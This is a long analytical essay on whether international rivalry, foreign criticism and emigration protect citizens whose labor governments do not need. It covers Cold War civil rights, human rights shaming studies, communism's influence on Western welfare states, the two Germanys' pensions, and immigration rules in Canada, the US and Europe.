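Segregationists used the Cold War to defend segregation. *Brown and Red* (Briker and Driver, 2022) shows that many of them sincerely believed integration would help the Soviet Union by setting Americans against one another and weakening the states relative to the central government. According to the paper, they included J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice and secretary of state, and dozens of governors and members of Congress. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, at least one federal court cited anticommunism when it rejected a challenge to segregation. In 1955 several southern states told the Supreme Court that the fight against communism required either segregation or very gradual change.

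Competition with a foreign power therefore gave both sides a patriotic argument, but it also gave the government a reason to silence people who complained abroad. In 1947 the NAACP, the largest Black civil rights organization, petitioned the United Nations about the treatment of Black Americans. Eleanor Roosevelt sat on the NAACP's board, but as an American delegate to the UN she refused to introduce the petition because she feared it would harm the country's reputation. Four years later the Civil Rights Congress, a more radical group, sent the UN a petition that accused the government of genocide and documented 153 killings. The State Department seized the passport of its leader, William Patterson. Dudziak concludes that the Cold War made limited reform possible but destroyed the lives of some people who wanted more.

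### What foreigners did not notice

A state that wants a better reputation will look for the easiest way to get one. When a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, segregated a visiting Haitian minister in 1947, American diplomats apologized and advised Haiti to consult the State Department before accepting private invitations. In Washington, hotels and restaurants sometimes turned away dark-skinned foreign officials, then admitted them once it was clear they were not American. These remedies protected foreigners from segregation but did nothing for Black Americans.

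The *Brown* ruling mattered much more, but it too could improve America's image without changing many schools. The Court put off enforcement for a year and then told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend Central High School, and newspapers around the world praised him. Arkansas then passed a "pupil placement law", which let local officials decide case by case whether a child could change schools. Other southern states used similar laws to keep most schools segregated. Dudziak found that newspapers that had followed Little Rock in detail did not report it when the Supreme Court upheld such laws.

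The share of Black children in the South who went to school with white children rose from about 1% in the 1963–64 school year to about 91% in 1972–73. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, who compiled these figures, gives most of the credit to Congress and the executive branch, which from 1964 could cut off federal money to segregated schools. Tushnet (2004), in *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education*, thinks Rosenberg underrates the Brown ruling's political importance but agrees that it did not transform southern schooling.

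### Votes, boycotts and moving north

Black Americans also had leverage of their own. Many had moved from the South to northern cities, where they could vote, and some of those cities were in states that could decide a presidential election. In November 1947 Clark Clifford, an adviser to President Harry Truman, warned him that Black voters might back the Republicans in 1948 and urged him to recommend the strongest measures he could to protect minorities. The program could be bold because Clifford expected Congress to reject most of it. Truman won, and some historians think Black voters in northern cities gave him his margin of victory.

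Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces, his most concrete achievement in civil rights, during that campaign. The labor leader A. Philip Randolph had called for civil disobedience against the segregated military. In 1955 and 1956 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the city's bus passengers, boycotted its buses for more than a year. The boycott cost the bus company much of its income, but segregation on the buses ended only after another court ruling.

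Foreign opinion explains well why the State and Justice Departments took the side they did. It explains less about Truman, who had an election to win, and very little about the enforcement that finally changed the schools. It also depended partly on the movement, since, as Dudziak points out, conflicts in American towns became world news only because local people had organized them.

Citizens without work could vote and organize protests for foreign reporters to cover, but they could boycott a bus company only if they had money for the fare.

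### Does naming and shaming work?

Foreign criticism is much better organized now than it was in 1946. Journalists, governments, UN bodies and groups such as Amnesty International practice naming and shaming, which means publicly criticizing a government for abuses to change its conduct. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first worldwide statistical test of whether this works, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000.

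Each country received a yearly score from 0 to 3, with one point each for criticism by Amnesty, critical coverage in *Newsweek* or *The Economist*, and condemnation by the UN Commission on Human Rights. Hafner-Burton compared these scores with two measures of what governments did afterward. Political terror, meaning killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, was scored from 0 to 8, and violations of political rights, such as unfair elections, from 0 to 6.

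Political rights improved slightly. Three years after the criticism, each extra source was associated with violations 0.07 points lower, so a government that all three sources had criticized would be about 0.2 points better than one that none had. Terror did not fall, and it rose slightly after criticism by Amnesty. Governments that drew wider criticism also used torture and disappearances slightly more.

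The rise in terror may not be an effect of the criticism, because critics pay most attention to countries where things are getting worse. Hafner-Burton controlled for each country's earlier record, its wealth and any wars. In a further test, she used only the differences in criticism that could be predicted from other facts, such as the size of a country's army and how often it missed votes at the UN. Criticism was still weakly associated with better political rights, but the result for terror was too imprecise to support a conclusion. The test is also valid only if army size has no direct effect on repression, which is doubtful. The safest conclusion is that public criticism did not reduce terror but may have improved political rights a little.

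Hafner-Burton gives two reasons why governments might improve elections but not stop torture, and finds both in Nigeria. The first is that abuse can be part of a government's strategy. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, held local elections partly to satisfy foreign critics, while his forces terrorized citizens to keep them from the polls. The second is that a government may lack the capacity to stop abuse. Olusegun Obasanjo, elected president after military rule, opened investigations into past abuses and dismissed senior officers, but could not stop fighting between ethnic groups that killed almost 1,000 people within a few months. Elections are also easier for foreigners to see than what happens in a police cell, just as the troops in Little Rock were easier to see than the paperwork that followed.

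### Allies inside the country

Foreign criticism seems to work better when people inside the country can use it. In a 2012 study summarized in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, the political scientists Amanda Murdie and David Davis combined data on where international human rights organizations had a local presence with data on more than 400 of their activities aimed at governments. They concluded that criticism from these organizations was rarely enough by itself, and that governments improved when the organizations also worked inside the country or when other governments and outside groups joined in.

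Kenneth Roth, the longtime head of Human Rights Watch, came to a similar view. In a passage quoted by Canadian Lawyer, he wrote that the best public to target is the one in the country where the abuse is taking place. He considered foreign publics useful mainly if their own governments gave the offender aid or traded with it. On this view, the force of foreign opinion depends on either the offending country's citizens or other governments' aid and trade.

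Research on treaties also supports this view. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, argued that governments often ratify human rights treaties for show and sometimes behave worse afterward. The political scientist Beth Simmons was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She found that treaties made the most difference in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People in stable democracies already had most of the rights in question, and people under harsh dictatorships could not safely use a treaty. Citizens of countries in between had rights to gain, and could invoke a treaty in court or organize around it.

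These two findings are compatible, because a treaty can be an empty promise when a government signs it and become useful once people at home can demand that the government keep it. Idle citizens could therefore expect some help from abroad if they still had newspapers, courts and associations, but if they had lost all of those, they would need the help more and probably benefit less from it.

### Who criticizes whom

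Foreign attention does not reliably go to the worst abuses. According to Hafner-Burton, eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror in 2000, but only three of them were among the ten that Amnesty criticized most. Those ten also included Britain and the United States. Amnesty reported more on powerful countries, and Western magazines more on rich and populous ones. This focus makes sense for organizations that want to influence public debate, but it leaves people in small, poor countries with less protection.

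Governments choose their targets for political reasons too. The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records every few years. They found that governments went easier on their friends, although those under review were more likely to accept criticism from a friend than similar criticism from anyone else. The critics with the most influence are therefore the least willing to speak. China has enough friends to escape some criticism entirely. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Council, which had replaced the earlier commission, voted 19 to 17 against debating the UN's own report on abuses in Xinjiang.

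Criticism from a rival can make matters worse. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman recalls that in 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned dissident. Some people in China suggested renaming the American embassy's street after Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. In Terman's view, such gestures often provoke defiance, because a government that gives in appears to be submitting to an enemy. If so, rivalry between states produces more criticism but makes it less persuasive. The Cold War case was different because, although the Soviet Union supplied much of the criticism, the American government was trying to impress Indians, Nigerians and others who had not chosen a side.

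Snyder (2019) is skeptical of shaming in general and cites the Trump administration's separation of migrant children from their parents, which caused an uproar "with unimpressive results". But President Trump signed an order ending the general practice in June 2018, though some separations continued. Much of the outcry came from American voters and politicians, including some in Trump's own party, so the episode is better evidence about the effects of domestic pressure than of foreign opinion.

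### Stopping abuse and providing an income

Even successful shaming would not be enough to protect idle citizens, because most campaigns demand that a government stop doing something. A government can stop torturing people without raising taxes, but supporting millions of people costs money every year, and it has to take that money from someone who may have more influence than its foreign critics.

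Roth argued in 2004 that shaming works best when it is clear what the violation is, who is responsible and what would put it right. All three are usually clear when police beat a prisoner. But when a family cannot afford food, the government can blame the economy, an earlier government or the family itself, and experts will disagree about the remedy. Roth therefore thought that groups like his should concentrate on cases in which a government denied people benefits arbitrarily or discriminated against them. By that standard, a state that paid everyone equally little would be harder to shame than one that paid pensions to everyone except one minority.

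The main treaty on the subject, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, has the same weakness. It recognizes rights to social security and an adequate standard of living, but it commits governments only to achieving them gradually, within their available resources. A rich government can nearly always say it is making progress. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it.

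There is much less statistical evidence on whether foreign criticism raises incomes than on whether it reduces repression. Hafner-Burton's measures don't cover poverty. Individual cases are not encouraging. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, published harsh reports on the United States in 2018 and Britain in 2019. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, replied that it was ridiculous for the organization to examine poverty in America, and British ministers also rejected Alston's findings. Neither government had much to fear, because no rival was winning allies by advertising its own unemployment benefits, as the Soviet Union had once advertised its commitment to racial equality. Communism may have put pressure on Western welfare spending in other ways, however.

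American courts drew a similar line between equal treatment and income. After *Brown*, lawyers for poor people tried to copy the NAACP's strategy and win a constitutional right to public assistance, including housing and enough money to live on. Tushnet recounts that they won a significant number of cases, but only because states had broken existing laws, not because the Constitution guaranteed an income. Congress could therefore change the laws and take away what they had won.

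Rankings may work better for economic rights, because they let outsiders compare governments without proving that any of them broke a rule. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime after the US State Department started grading them on it, particularly if their grades were poor. But passing a criminal law is easy, and the lowest grade can cost a country some American aid, so concern for reputation may explain only part of the change.

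The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy they made it to start and run a company, also led many governments to change their rules, because a good rank advertised their countries to investors. The bank abandoned the index in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. The alterations show how much some governments cared about their rank. A ranking of how well countries treat people without work would not help governments attract investors in this way, and a high rank might even worry a government that did not want to attract poor migrants.

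Foreign opinion is more likely to secure a bare minimum for these citizens than a decent income. Starving crowds and mass evictions make shocking pictures, and a government that wanted to be respected abroad would try to avoid them. It would have much less reason to worry about a monthly payment that bought a little less each year.

### Pressure since 2025

For decades, the United States was the most powerful government that regularly criticized others over human rights, though often selectively. It has now given up much of that role. In February 2025 President Trump ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council, as he had in 2018. Also in 2025, his administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, and canceled most of the State Department's grants for democracy and human rights abroad. That November the United States did not attend the UN's Universal Periodic Review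 of its own human rights record. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including UN Women and International IDEA, which publishes assessments of democracy around the world.

These changes also make abuses harder to measure. The State Department has published reports on other countries' human rights records since the 1970s, and researchers have relied on them heavily, including Hafner-Burton for her measure of terror. The edition published in August 2025 was much shorter than earlier ones and dropped or shortened sections on topics such as corruption and discrimination. Freedom House, the source of Hafner-Burton's measure of political rights, got most of its budget from American government grants and had to cut programs when the government froze foreign aid.

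The US government still puts pressure on other countries when it suits the administration. In July 2025 it used a law meant to punish human rights abusers to sanction Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge overseeing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro, an ally of Trump. It lifted the sanctions that December. People who hope for foreign protection may find that a powerful government sides with its own leader's allies instead.

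European governments have not filled the gap. The European Union and Britain set up systems in 2020 for freezing the assets of foreign human rights abusers, and they still fund rights groups abroad. But Britain, Germany and France have been cutting foreign aid, and Britain has said it is doing so to pay for defense. In December 2025 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said his office had received about $90 million less than it needed that year and had lost around 300 jobs. Military competition is taking money from the organizations that make competition for reputation possible. If governments come to need their citizens less, fewer people abroad may be paid to monitor how those citizens are treated.

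## Did the communist threat expand Western welfare states?

Communist governments advertised full employment and free health care as well as racial equality. Some historians think this competition made Western governments spend more on their citizens. The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm made the best-known version of this claim in 1990, as communist rule was collapsing in Eastern Europe. He argued that Western workers owed their social security, high wages and full employment to fear of communism. He wrote that Stalin, despite the harm he did at home, "was good for the common people in the West". *Guns and Butter?* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2011) set out to test this claim.

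Western governments may have feared that workers at home would revolt, or that voters would compare capitalism with communism and prefer communism. If they feared revolt, benefits should have grown most where radicals were strong, and gone mainly to people who could strike or fight. If they feared the comparison, they should have responded to what communist states provided, especially near the border, where people could see it. Fear of comparison could help even people who posed no threat to the government, as with comparisons between neighboring states.

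### Norway after the Russian Revolution

The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in 1917, founded the Communist International, or Comintern, in 1919 to promote revolution abroad. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) studied how elites in other countries responded. Their main case is Norway, which stayed neutral in the First World War, so its reforms were not a reward for fighting.

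Radicals took control of the Norwegian Labor Party, which joined the Comintern in 1919. The next year the Conservative prime minister, Otto Halvorsen, said he expected "the hardest of civil wars" and set out who should take over if a coup removed his government. Parliament had rejected earlier proposals for an eight-hour working day, including in 1909 and 1915, but passed one in 1919. According to Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, the head of the main employers' federation admitted that it would once have fought such a demand with every means it had. Parliament also adopted proportional representation, which gave socialists a fairer share of seats, and extended the vote to people on poor relief, whom Britain had long excluded. Meanwhile, the government repressed the most radical workers.

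When the fear of communism faded in Norway in 1923 and 1924, the reforms already in force survived, but politicians dropped those they had only promised. Workers, who could strike, kept their eight-hour day. Old people were left waiting for a pension. In 1923 the Conservative minister of social affairs defended a new pension law as "policy aimed at the preservation of society". Parliament passed it, but it never took effect, and Norway had no national old-age pension until 1936.

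Politicians' talk of revolution may exaggerate how much they feared it. The historian Sandrine Kott (2017) points out in *Ende des Staatssozialismus* that social democrats and moderate union leaders used the danger of revolution to win over reluctant employers. In Kott's view, they largely created the idea that social policy was a defense against revolution. This objection is weaker for Norway, where conservatives and employers who had long opposed the reforms also spoke of the danger.

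To test the argument elsewhere, Rasmussen and Knutsen used invitations to Comintern's first congress to measure how much elites had to fear. The Bolsheviks invited only groups they considered radical enough. Countries with invited groups shortened the legal working week more than others did. *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* reports that in 1925 these countries' sickness benefits lasted 16 to 30 weeks longer than other countries', and their unemployment benefits 6 to 8 weeks longer.

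But the invitations went to groups in most of Europe, the United States, Australia and Japan, so they may partly reflect which countries had large industries. Rasmussen and Knutsen adjust for differences in wealth, population and war experience, but that may not fully remove the problem. Their data also assign a 72-hour week to any country without a national law on working hours, so a first law setting a 48-hour week counts as a cut of 24 hours, even if most factories already had shorter weeks.

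### Spending on both sides of the Iron Curtain

Obinger and Schmitt tested the comparison between systems. They looked at 16 Western European countries and five communist ones (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union) from 1961 to 1989. For each country and year, they estimated

change in social spending = *ρ* × average change in the rival bloc + effects of other factors.

They measured spending as a share of national output. The other factors included income, growth, employment, the share of older people and how much the country already spent. A positive *ρ* means that a country tended to raise its spending when the rival bloc raised its own.

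Obinger and Schmitt estimated that if communist countries raised social spending by an average of 1% of their output, a Western country would typically raise its own by an extra 0.28% of GDP the following year (*ρ* = 0.28). The same estimate applied to communist countries responding to the West. The effect remained when Obinger and Schmitt allowed for countries copying others in their own bloc.

The result looks much less secure when divided by period and region. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

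| Period | *ρ*, both blocs | *ρ*, Western Europe only |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 0.28* | 0.06 |
| 1960s | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| 1970s | 0.48* | 0.76* |
| 1980s | 0.22 | 0.10 |

For Western Europe, then, the evidence comes entirely from the 1970s. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that the two sides competed mainly in weapons during the 1960s and turned to welfare once relations improved. That is possible, but it fits poorly with Hobsbawm's emphasis on fear. Fear of communism should have been greatest soon after the Second World War, when people still remembered the mass unemployment of the 1930s and communist parties were at their most popular. Obinger and Schmitt cannot test that period because most communist countries lack spending data for the 1950s.

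Being close to the rival bloc made no clear difference either. Obinger and Schmitt expected Austria or Finland to respond more than Portugal, but a version of their model that gave more weight to nearby rivals performed slightly worse than one that weighted all rivals equally. If governments were afraid of revolution, a strong communist party at home should have increased the effect, but it did not.

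The evidence is also thinner than it would be if the 424 observations for Western Europe were independent. In the main version, every Western country faces the same Eastern average in a given year, so the estimate for the 1970s depends on only ten different values. Anything else that raised spending across Western Europe in those years could look like a response to communism. The oil crises may have done so, since they slowed growth and raised unemployment. Obinger and Schmitt report that the result holds after they account for the crises, unemployment and general trends, but these causes are hard to separate with only ten years of data.

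The figures also omit much of the support communist states gave their people, including subsidies for food and other everyday goods, which took up more than a fifth of East Germany's state budget in the 1980s. The study leaves out East Germany altogether because data for the 1960s were lacking. It provides some evidence that welfare spending in the two blocs rose together, but it cannot show that communism caused much of the growth in the West.

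### When anticommunism blocked reform

Fear of communism could also hold back welfare spending. In the United States, employers' and doctors' lobbies and many Republicans attacked social reforms as socialist and un-American. According to Kott, West German conservatives cited East Germany as a reason to reject an old social democratic demand to merge the country's many insurance funds into one. Obinger and Lee (2013), in *The Cold War and the welfare state in divided Korea and Germany*, therefore distinguish competition, in which a government tries to outdo its rival, from demarcation, in which it tries to differ from its rival.

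Domestic politics helped decide which of these prevailed. In Denmark, social democrats competed with communists for influence in the trade unions and used social reforms to keep workers on their side. In France, communists regularly won more than a quarter of the vote in the 1940s and 1950s. They did little to design the postwar social security system, but a communist minister of labor, Ambroise Croizat, helped put it into effect. Kott concludes that the communist threat helped welfare reform where reform movements were strong enough to exploit it, and hindered reform where they were weak, as in the United States.

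This variety makes any single estimate of communism's effect hard to interpret. Petersen (2013), in *The early Cold War and the Western welfare state*, considers the connection too complex for a general theory. A later book that Petersen co-edited, *The Cold War and Welfare State Development in Industrialized Countries* (2026), traces five ways the conflict could have affected social policy and concludes that national security and social security developed together. Western welfare states might still have expanded without the Cold War, because rapid economic growth made them affordable and parties had their own reasons to offer voters more.

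### After 1990

Public social spending in 18 long-standing members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, doubled from 10.6% of GDP in 1960 to 21.5% in 1990 and did not fall back after communism collapsed. If Western governments had been generous mainly because they feared communism, they should have become less generous. Average spending across the OECD's wider membership instead rose from roughly 17% of GDP in 1990 to 20% in 2019, jumped to 23% during the pandemic and was about 21% in 2022. Spending fell as a share of GDP in Sweden but rose considerably in France, Germany and the United States.

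Higher spending does not prove that governments became more generous, because populations also aged. Suppose a country spends 8% of GDP on pensions when 12% of its people are over 65. If the share of people over 65 rises to 18%, about the OECD average now, and pensions keep pace with incomes, the country will spend 12% of GDP on pensions that are no more generous relative to incomes. Higher unemployment also raises spending, even if benefits are no more generous.

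Some governments did cut support for people without jobs. In 1996 the United States abolished its guarantee of cash aid to poor families with children and put time limits on federally funded aid. In 2005 Germany replaced earnings-related assistance for the long-term unemployed with a flat, means-tested payment. These changes fit Hobsbawm's argument better than the spending totals do. But Britain had already abolished the earnings-related part of its unemployment benefit in 1982, when relations with the Soviet Union were very tense. Social spending in Western Europe also stopped rising as a share of GDP in the early 1980s. Slow growth and high unemployment had put pressure on welfare budgets well before communism fell.

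Governments also created expensive new benefits after the communist threat had ended. Germany introduced insurance for long-term care in 1995, and the United States greatly expanded health coverage from 2010. Old people and their families vote in large numbers, and politicians found it easier to cut aid to smaller groups with less influence.

The end of the Cold War is an imperfect test of the communist threat's influence. Benefits create millions of recipients who will defend them, so a welfare state built partly out of fear of communism could outlast that fear. Kott thinks the decline of communist parties after 1989 weakened efforts to improve social policy because other parties no longer had to compete with them. The evidence fits a modest effect of this kind, but not the collapse one would expect if fear had been the main support for Western welfare states.

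Today's rivalry between the United States and China puts less pressure on either country to look after people without work. China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in 2021 against "welfarism" that supports lazy people. American voters who want better unemployment benefits are unlikely to point to China as an example.

### Pensioners in the two Germanys

Comparisons between East and West should have mattered most in divided Germany, where people on both sides shared a language and often had relatives across the border. The treatment of pensioners there is also a useful test of whether rivalry between states protects people whose labor governments no longer need.

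West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, announced a broad welfare reform in 1953, partly to keep the country attractive to East Germans. In 1957 his government raised pensions by more than half and tied them to wages. Torp (2024), in *Kampf der Systeme?*, finds that in the 1950s politicians in both German states constantly compared their pensions with the other side's. The comparisons then became less important, especially in the West. Even at their height, they had little influence on how either state organized its pension system. West German pensioners could also vote, and Adenauer faced an election later in 1957, which his party won with an absolute majority.

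Torp concludes that rivalry mattered much more to East German pension policy, yet in the early 1970s most East German pensioners lived below the poverty line. *Rentner im Arbeiter- und Bauernstaat* (Otte 2014) describes how many kept working past retirement age, probably in part because their pensions were low. The government gave better treatment to people it depended on. Obinger and Schmitt note that communist states gave higher pensions to soldiers, police officers and senior officials. East Germany also expanded childcare and maternity leave, partly because it was short of workers and wanted mothers to keep their jobs.

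Communist leaders made their biggest social promises after workers had shown they could revolt. East German workers rose up in 1953, and strikes and riots shook Poland in 1970 and 1971. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then urged his allies to improve social policy. East Germany's new leader, Erich Honecker, promised more consumer goods and over a million new homes. He raised pensions too, but not enough to lift most pensioners out of hardship.

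Besides having competitive elections, West Germany was much richer than East Germany and could have afforded better pensions under almost any government. But East Germany found the money for housing, subsidies and a large security service, so its pensioners were poor partly because the government chose to spend on other things. East Germany's government had more to fear from being compared with its rival, but its pensioners could not vote it out and could do it little harm by stopping work.

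## Who can leave a country, and whom other countries admit

A threat to leave works only if people can go, another country will take them in, and their own government minds losing them. Until 1961, East Germans who disliked their government could move to West Germany, which regarded them as fellow citizens and accepted nearly all who came. The force of their threat therefore depended mostly on whether East Germany wanted to keep them.

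### Whom East Germany wanted to keep

About 3.6 million people left East Germany, a country of some 18 million, for the West before the Berlin Wall went up. Obinger and Schmitt note that most of them were young and highly skilled, and that communist economies were often short of workers. The exodus led to concessions at least once. In June 1953 Soviet leaders, alarmed that 447,000 people had fled since the start of 1951, told the East German government to ease its pressure on farmers, small businesses and churches. The government did so but kept a recent increase in work quotas, and workers rose up within days. People kept leaving, and in August 1961 the government closed the border in Berlin.

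Obinger and Schmitt describe welfare as a less totalitarian way to keep people from leaving. But East Germany made its largest social promises in the 1970s, when hardly anyone could leave, so fear of emigration probably had little to do with them.

From November 1964, East Germany let pensioners visit relatives in the West for up to four weeks a year, while its guards still shot at younger people trying to cross the border. If a pensioner didn't come back, West Germany paid the pension instead of East Germany. Pensioners could therefore leave more easily than almost anyone else, but the ability to leave gave them no leverage because the government could manage without them.

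Hirschman returned to the East German case in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). For decades, leaving had been an alternative to protest. Many potential opposition leaders went west, and the government expelled some critics and sold West Germany the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners. In 1989 emigration and protest together brought down the regime. Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, and thousands of East Germans crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. Everyone could now watch on television what had once been a private act. In Leipzig some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, and others answered that they were staying.

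The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German counties and found that emigration encouraged protest only up to a point. Beyond that point, too many of the people who might have joined in had left.

### Three people who might threaten to leave

Few people have a rich neighboring country that will accept them automatically. For everyone else, an exit threat depends heavily on money and skills.

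| | Can they go? | Will another country take them? | Will their government mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich person | Yes | Usually, at a price | Yes, if it loses taxes or investment |
| Skilled worker | Usually | Often, if young and in demand | Yes, while it needs the work |
| Idle citizen without savings | Only with help | Rarely | Probably not, since it saves on support |

Moving costs money, which partly explains why emigration tends to rise as very poor countries grow richer. The economist Michael Clemens found that emigration starts to fall only once income per person passes roughly $10,000 a year.

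Some governments have helped unwanted people leave. After 1834, English parishes could raise money to send poor residents overseas. Massachusetts, meanwhile, was shipping some destitute Irish immigrants back across the Atlantic. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave from the port of Mariel and put some prisoners and psychiatric patients on the boats. In these cases *L* was negative, a possibility that Clark, Golder and Golder leave out of their model.

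### Applying to Canada without a job

Canada shows how a country that wants immigrants chooses among them. Its Express Entry system ranks skilled applicants by points and invites those with the highest scores to apply for permanent residence. Consider a single person of 35 with a bachelor's degree and excellent English, but no work experience and no job offer. The Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria*, revised on November 3, 2026, would give this person the following score:

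| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 35 | 77 |
| Bachelor's degree | 120 |
| English at level 9 in reading, writing, speaking and listening | 124 |
| Canadian work experience or a high-wage job offer | 0 |
| Extra for combining a degree with strong English | 25 |
| Total | 346 |

In a November 26 round for scientific and technical occupations, the lowest score among those invited was 547 (satinderbains, 2026, *Express Entry Draw November 26, 2026 Issues 600 New ITAs*; an ITA is an invitation to apply). In a round for French speakers a day earlier, it was 401 (Singh, 2026, *Latest Express Entry Draw On November 25 Issues 6,000 ITAs*). Good French would add 62 points to the applicant's score, bringing it to 408.

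But even the French speaker would get no invitation, because someone who has never worked cannot enter the ranking. The Government of Canada's *Federal Skilled Worker Program*, the main route for people applying from abroad, requires at least a year of skilled work in the past ten years. Most applicants without a Canadian job offer must also show they have enough money to settle. The two other federal programs in Express Entry require skilled work too.

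With three years of skilled work abroad, the same person could enter the pool with 396 points. A job offer in an occupation that pays at least twice the median wage would add 100 points. Waiting lowers the score, because the points for age fall to zero at 45.

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, wrote in *Consultations on Reforms to Express Entry's Federal High Skilled Programs* that it wanted to select people with "the highest earnings potential". More than 94% of the main applicants admitted through these programs between 2015 and 2022 had jobs. If machines made a skill worthless, a points system like Express Entry would have no reason to keep rewarding it, so an engineer who would be admitted today could be turned away later.

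Even now, skilled workers can't count on being admitted to another country. The approval rate for the American EB-1A visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability, fell from 75% near the end of Joe Biden's presidency to 32% by mid-2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania's path to US citizenship sees 'huge decline'* (2026).

### Proving that you will not need support

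Express Entry's federal programs account for only about 30% of the people Canada admits as permanent residents. Many others come as relatives of people already there, which could help an idle person with family in Canada. But the family member must usually promise to support the newcomer, and for parents and grandparents that promise lasts 20 years in most of the country.

Britain applies an income test even to its own citizens' families. A couple normally needs an income of at least £29,000 a year for a foreign spouse to move there, after an increase in April 2024. A citizen relying on savings alone needs £88,500, although people on certain disability and carers' benefits face an easier test. A citizen without work may therefore be unable to bring a spouse into the country, let alone move abroad.

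The United States has barred people likely to become a "public charge" since 1882. In January 2026 the State Department went further and paused immigrant visas for citizens of 75 countries, saying that too many migrants from them relied on welfare. A court struck down the pause. In October an appeals court let that decision stand but temporarily suspended part of the lower court's order on earlier refusals, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Appeals Court Keeps 75-Country Visa Pause Vacated* (2026). The State Department estimated that the pause had affected about 43,000 applications.

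### Buying a way in

The United States admits rich investors whether or not they work. Its EB-5 visa requires them to invest at least $1.05 million, or $800,000 in certain areas and projects, and to create ten full-time jobs, none of which they have to hold themselves (Rahman, 2026, *Green card update*). The basic filing fee for a lone investor rose from $3,675 to $7,615 on November 30, 2026, but the increase is unlikely to deter anyone with $800,000 to invest.

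President Trump's "gold card" requires a gift of money but no business. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), an individual can get faster treatment by giving the government $1 million, or a company can give $2 million on someone's behalf. The government treats the gift as evidence of "exceptional business ability". Demand has been much weaker than the card's promoters predicted. Applications opened in December 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported in late April that the government had approved one person and that hundreds were said to be waiting. A government court filing that month reported 338 requests, only 59 of which had led to full petitions. The Economic Policy Institute points out that applicants from countries with long visa queues, such as India and China, would probably still wait for years.

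Some countries sell citizenship. In 2025 a passport from Dominica, in the Caribbean, cost a single applicant at least $200,000. Malta charged €600,000 after three years of residence or €750,000 after one, and applicants also had to donate to charity and buy or rent a home there. A Maltese passport was worth so much because it let its holder live anywhere in the European Union. In April 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Malta was breaking EU law by selling citizenship, and Malta closed the program that July.

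Countries also object when another country sells access to them. In December 2025 the United States restricted visas for citizens of Dominica and of Antigua and Barbuda, citing the sale of citizenship to people who had never lived in those countries. Voters in the selling country can object too. In April 2025 Spain stopped giving residence to foreigners who bought €500,000 of property, after years of complaints about the cost of housing. Wealth still gets people into most countries, though the price and terms can change quickly.

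### Refugees and Europeans

Refugee law is the main exception to this selection. A country that has signed the 1951 Refugee Convention may not send people back to persecution, however little they could earn. But the convention covers only people persecuted for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. Unemployed citizens whose government let them go hungry might not qualify as refugees, unless it singled out a particular group.

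Refugees must also reach a country that will hear their claim. Heins (2020) observes that Hirschman, who himself fled Nazi Germany, did not foresee how hard this would become. At the end of 2024, about two thirds of refugees lived in neighboring countries, and nearly three quarters lived in low- and middle-income countries. In October 2025, the United States cut the number of refugees it would resettle in a year from 125,000 to 7,500. Refugee protection can save lives, but most governments that mistreat idle citizens would have little reason to fear that rich countries would admit them all.

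Free movement within the European Union is a broader right. Any EU citizen can spend three months in another member country without giving a reason. After that, people who are neither working nor looking for work need health insurance and enough money not to become a burden on the state. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could refuse a basic income benefit to Elisabeta Dano, a Romanian woman in Leipzig who had not been looking for work. After five years of legal residence these conditions no longer apply, but someone without money may not be able to stay legally for that long. (Whether generous benefits attract migrants in the first place is a separate question.)

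### When other people leave

Research on emigration gives mixed reasons to hope that people who can't leave will benefit when others do.

The political scientist Emily Sellars argued in a 2019 article that the chance to emigrate can weaken reform movements. According to a University of Oxford summary of her later book, people who could leave have less reason to take risks for change at home, and everyone else becomes less willing to join the movement because they expect it to fail. In an invented example, a village can win land only if 60 of its 100 families campaign for it. If 30 families would rather go to Texas, the campaign needs 60 of the remaining 70 and fails if 11 of them refuse. Frim-Abrams (2024) reports in *Seminar Summary* that Sellars draws on evidence about emigration, protest and land reform in Mexico from 1917 to 2000, and on El Salvador from the 1960s.

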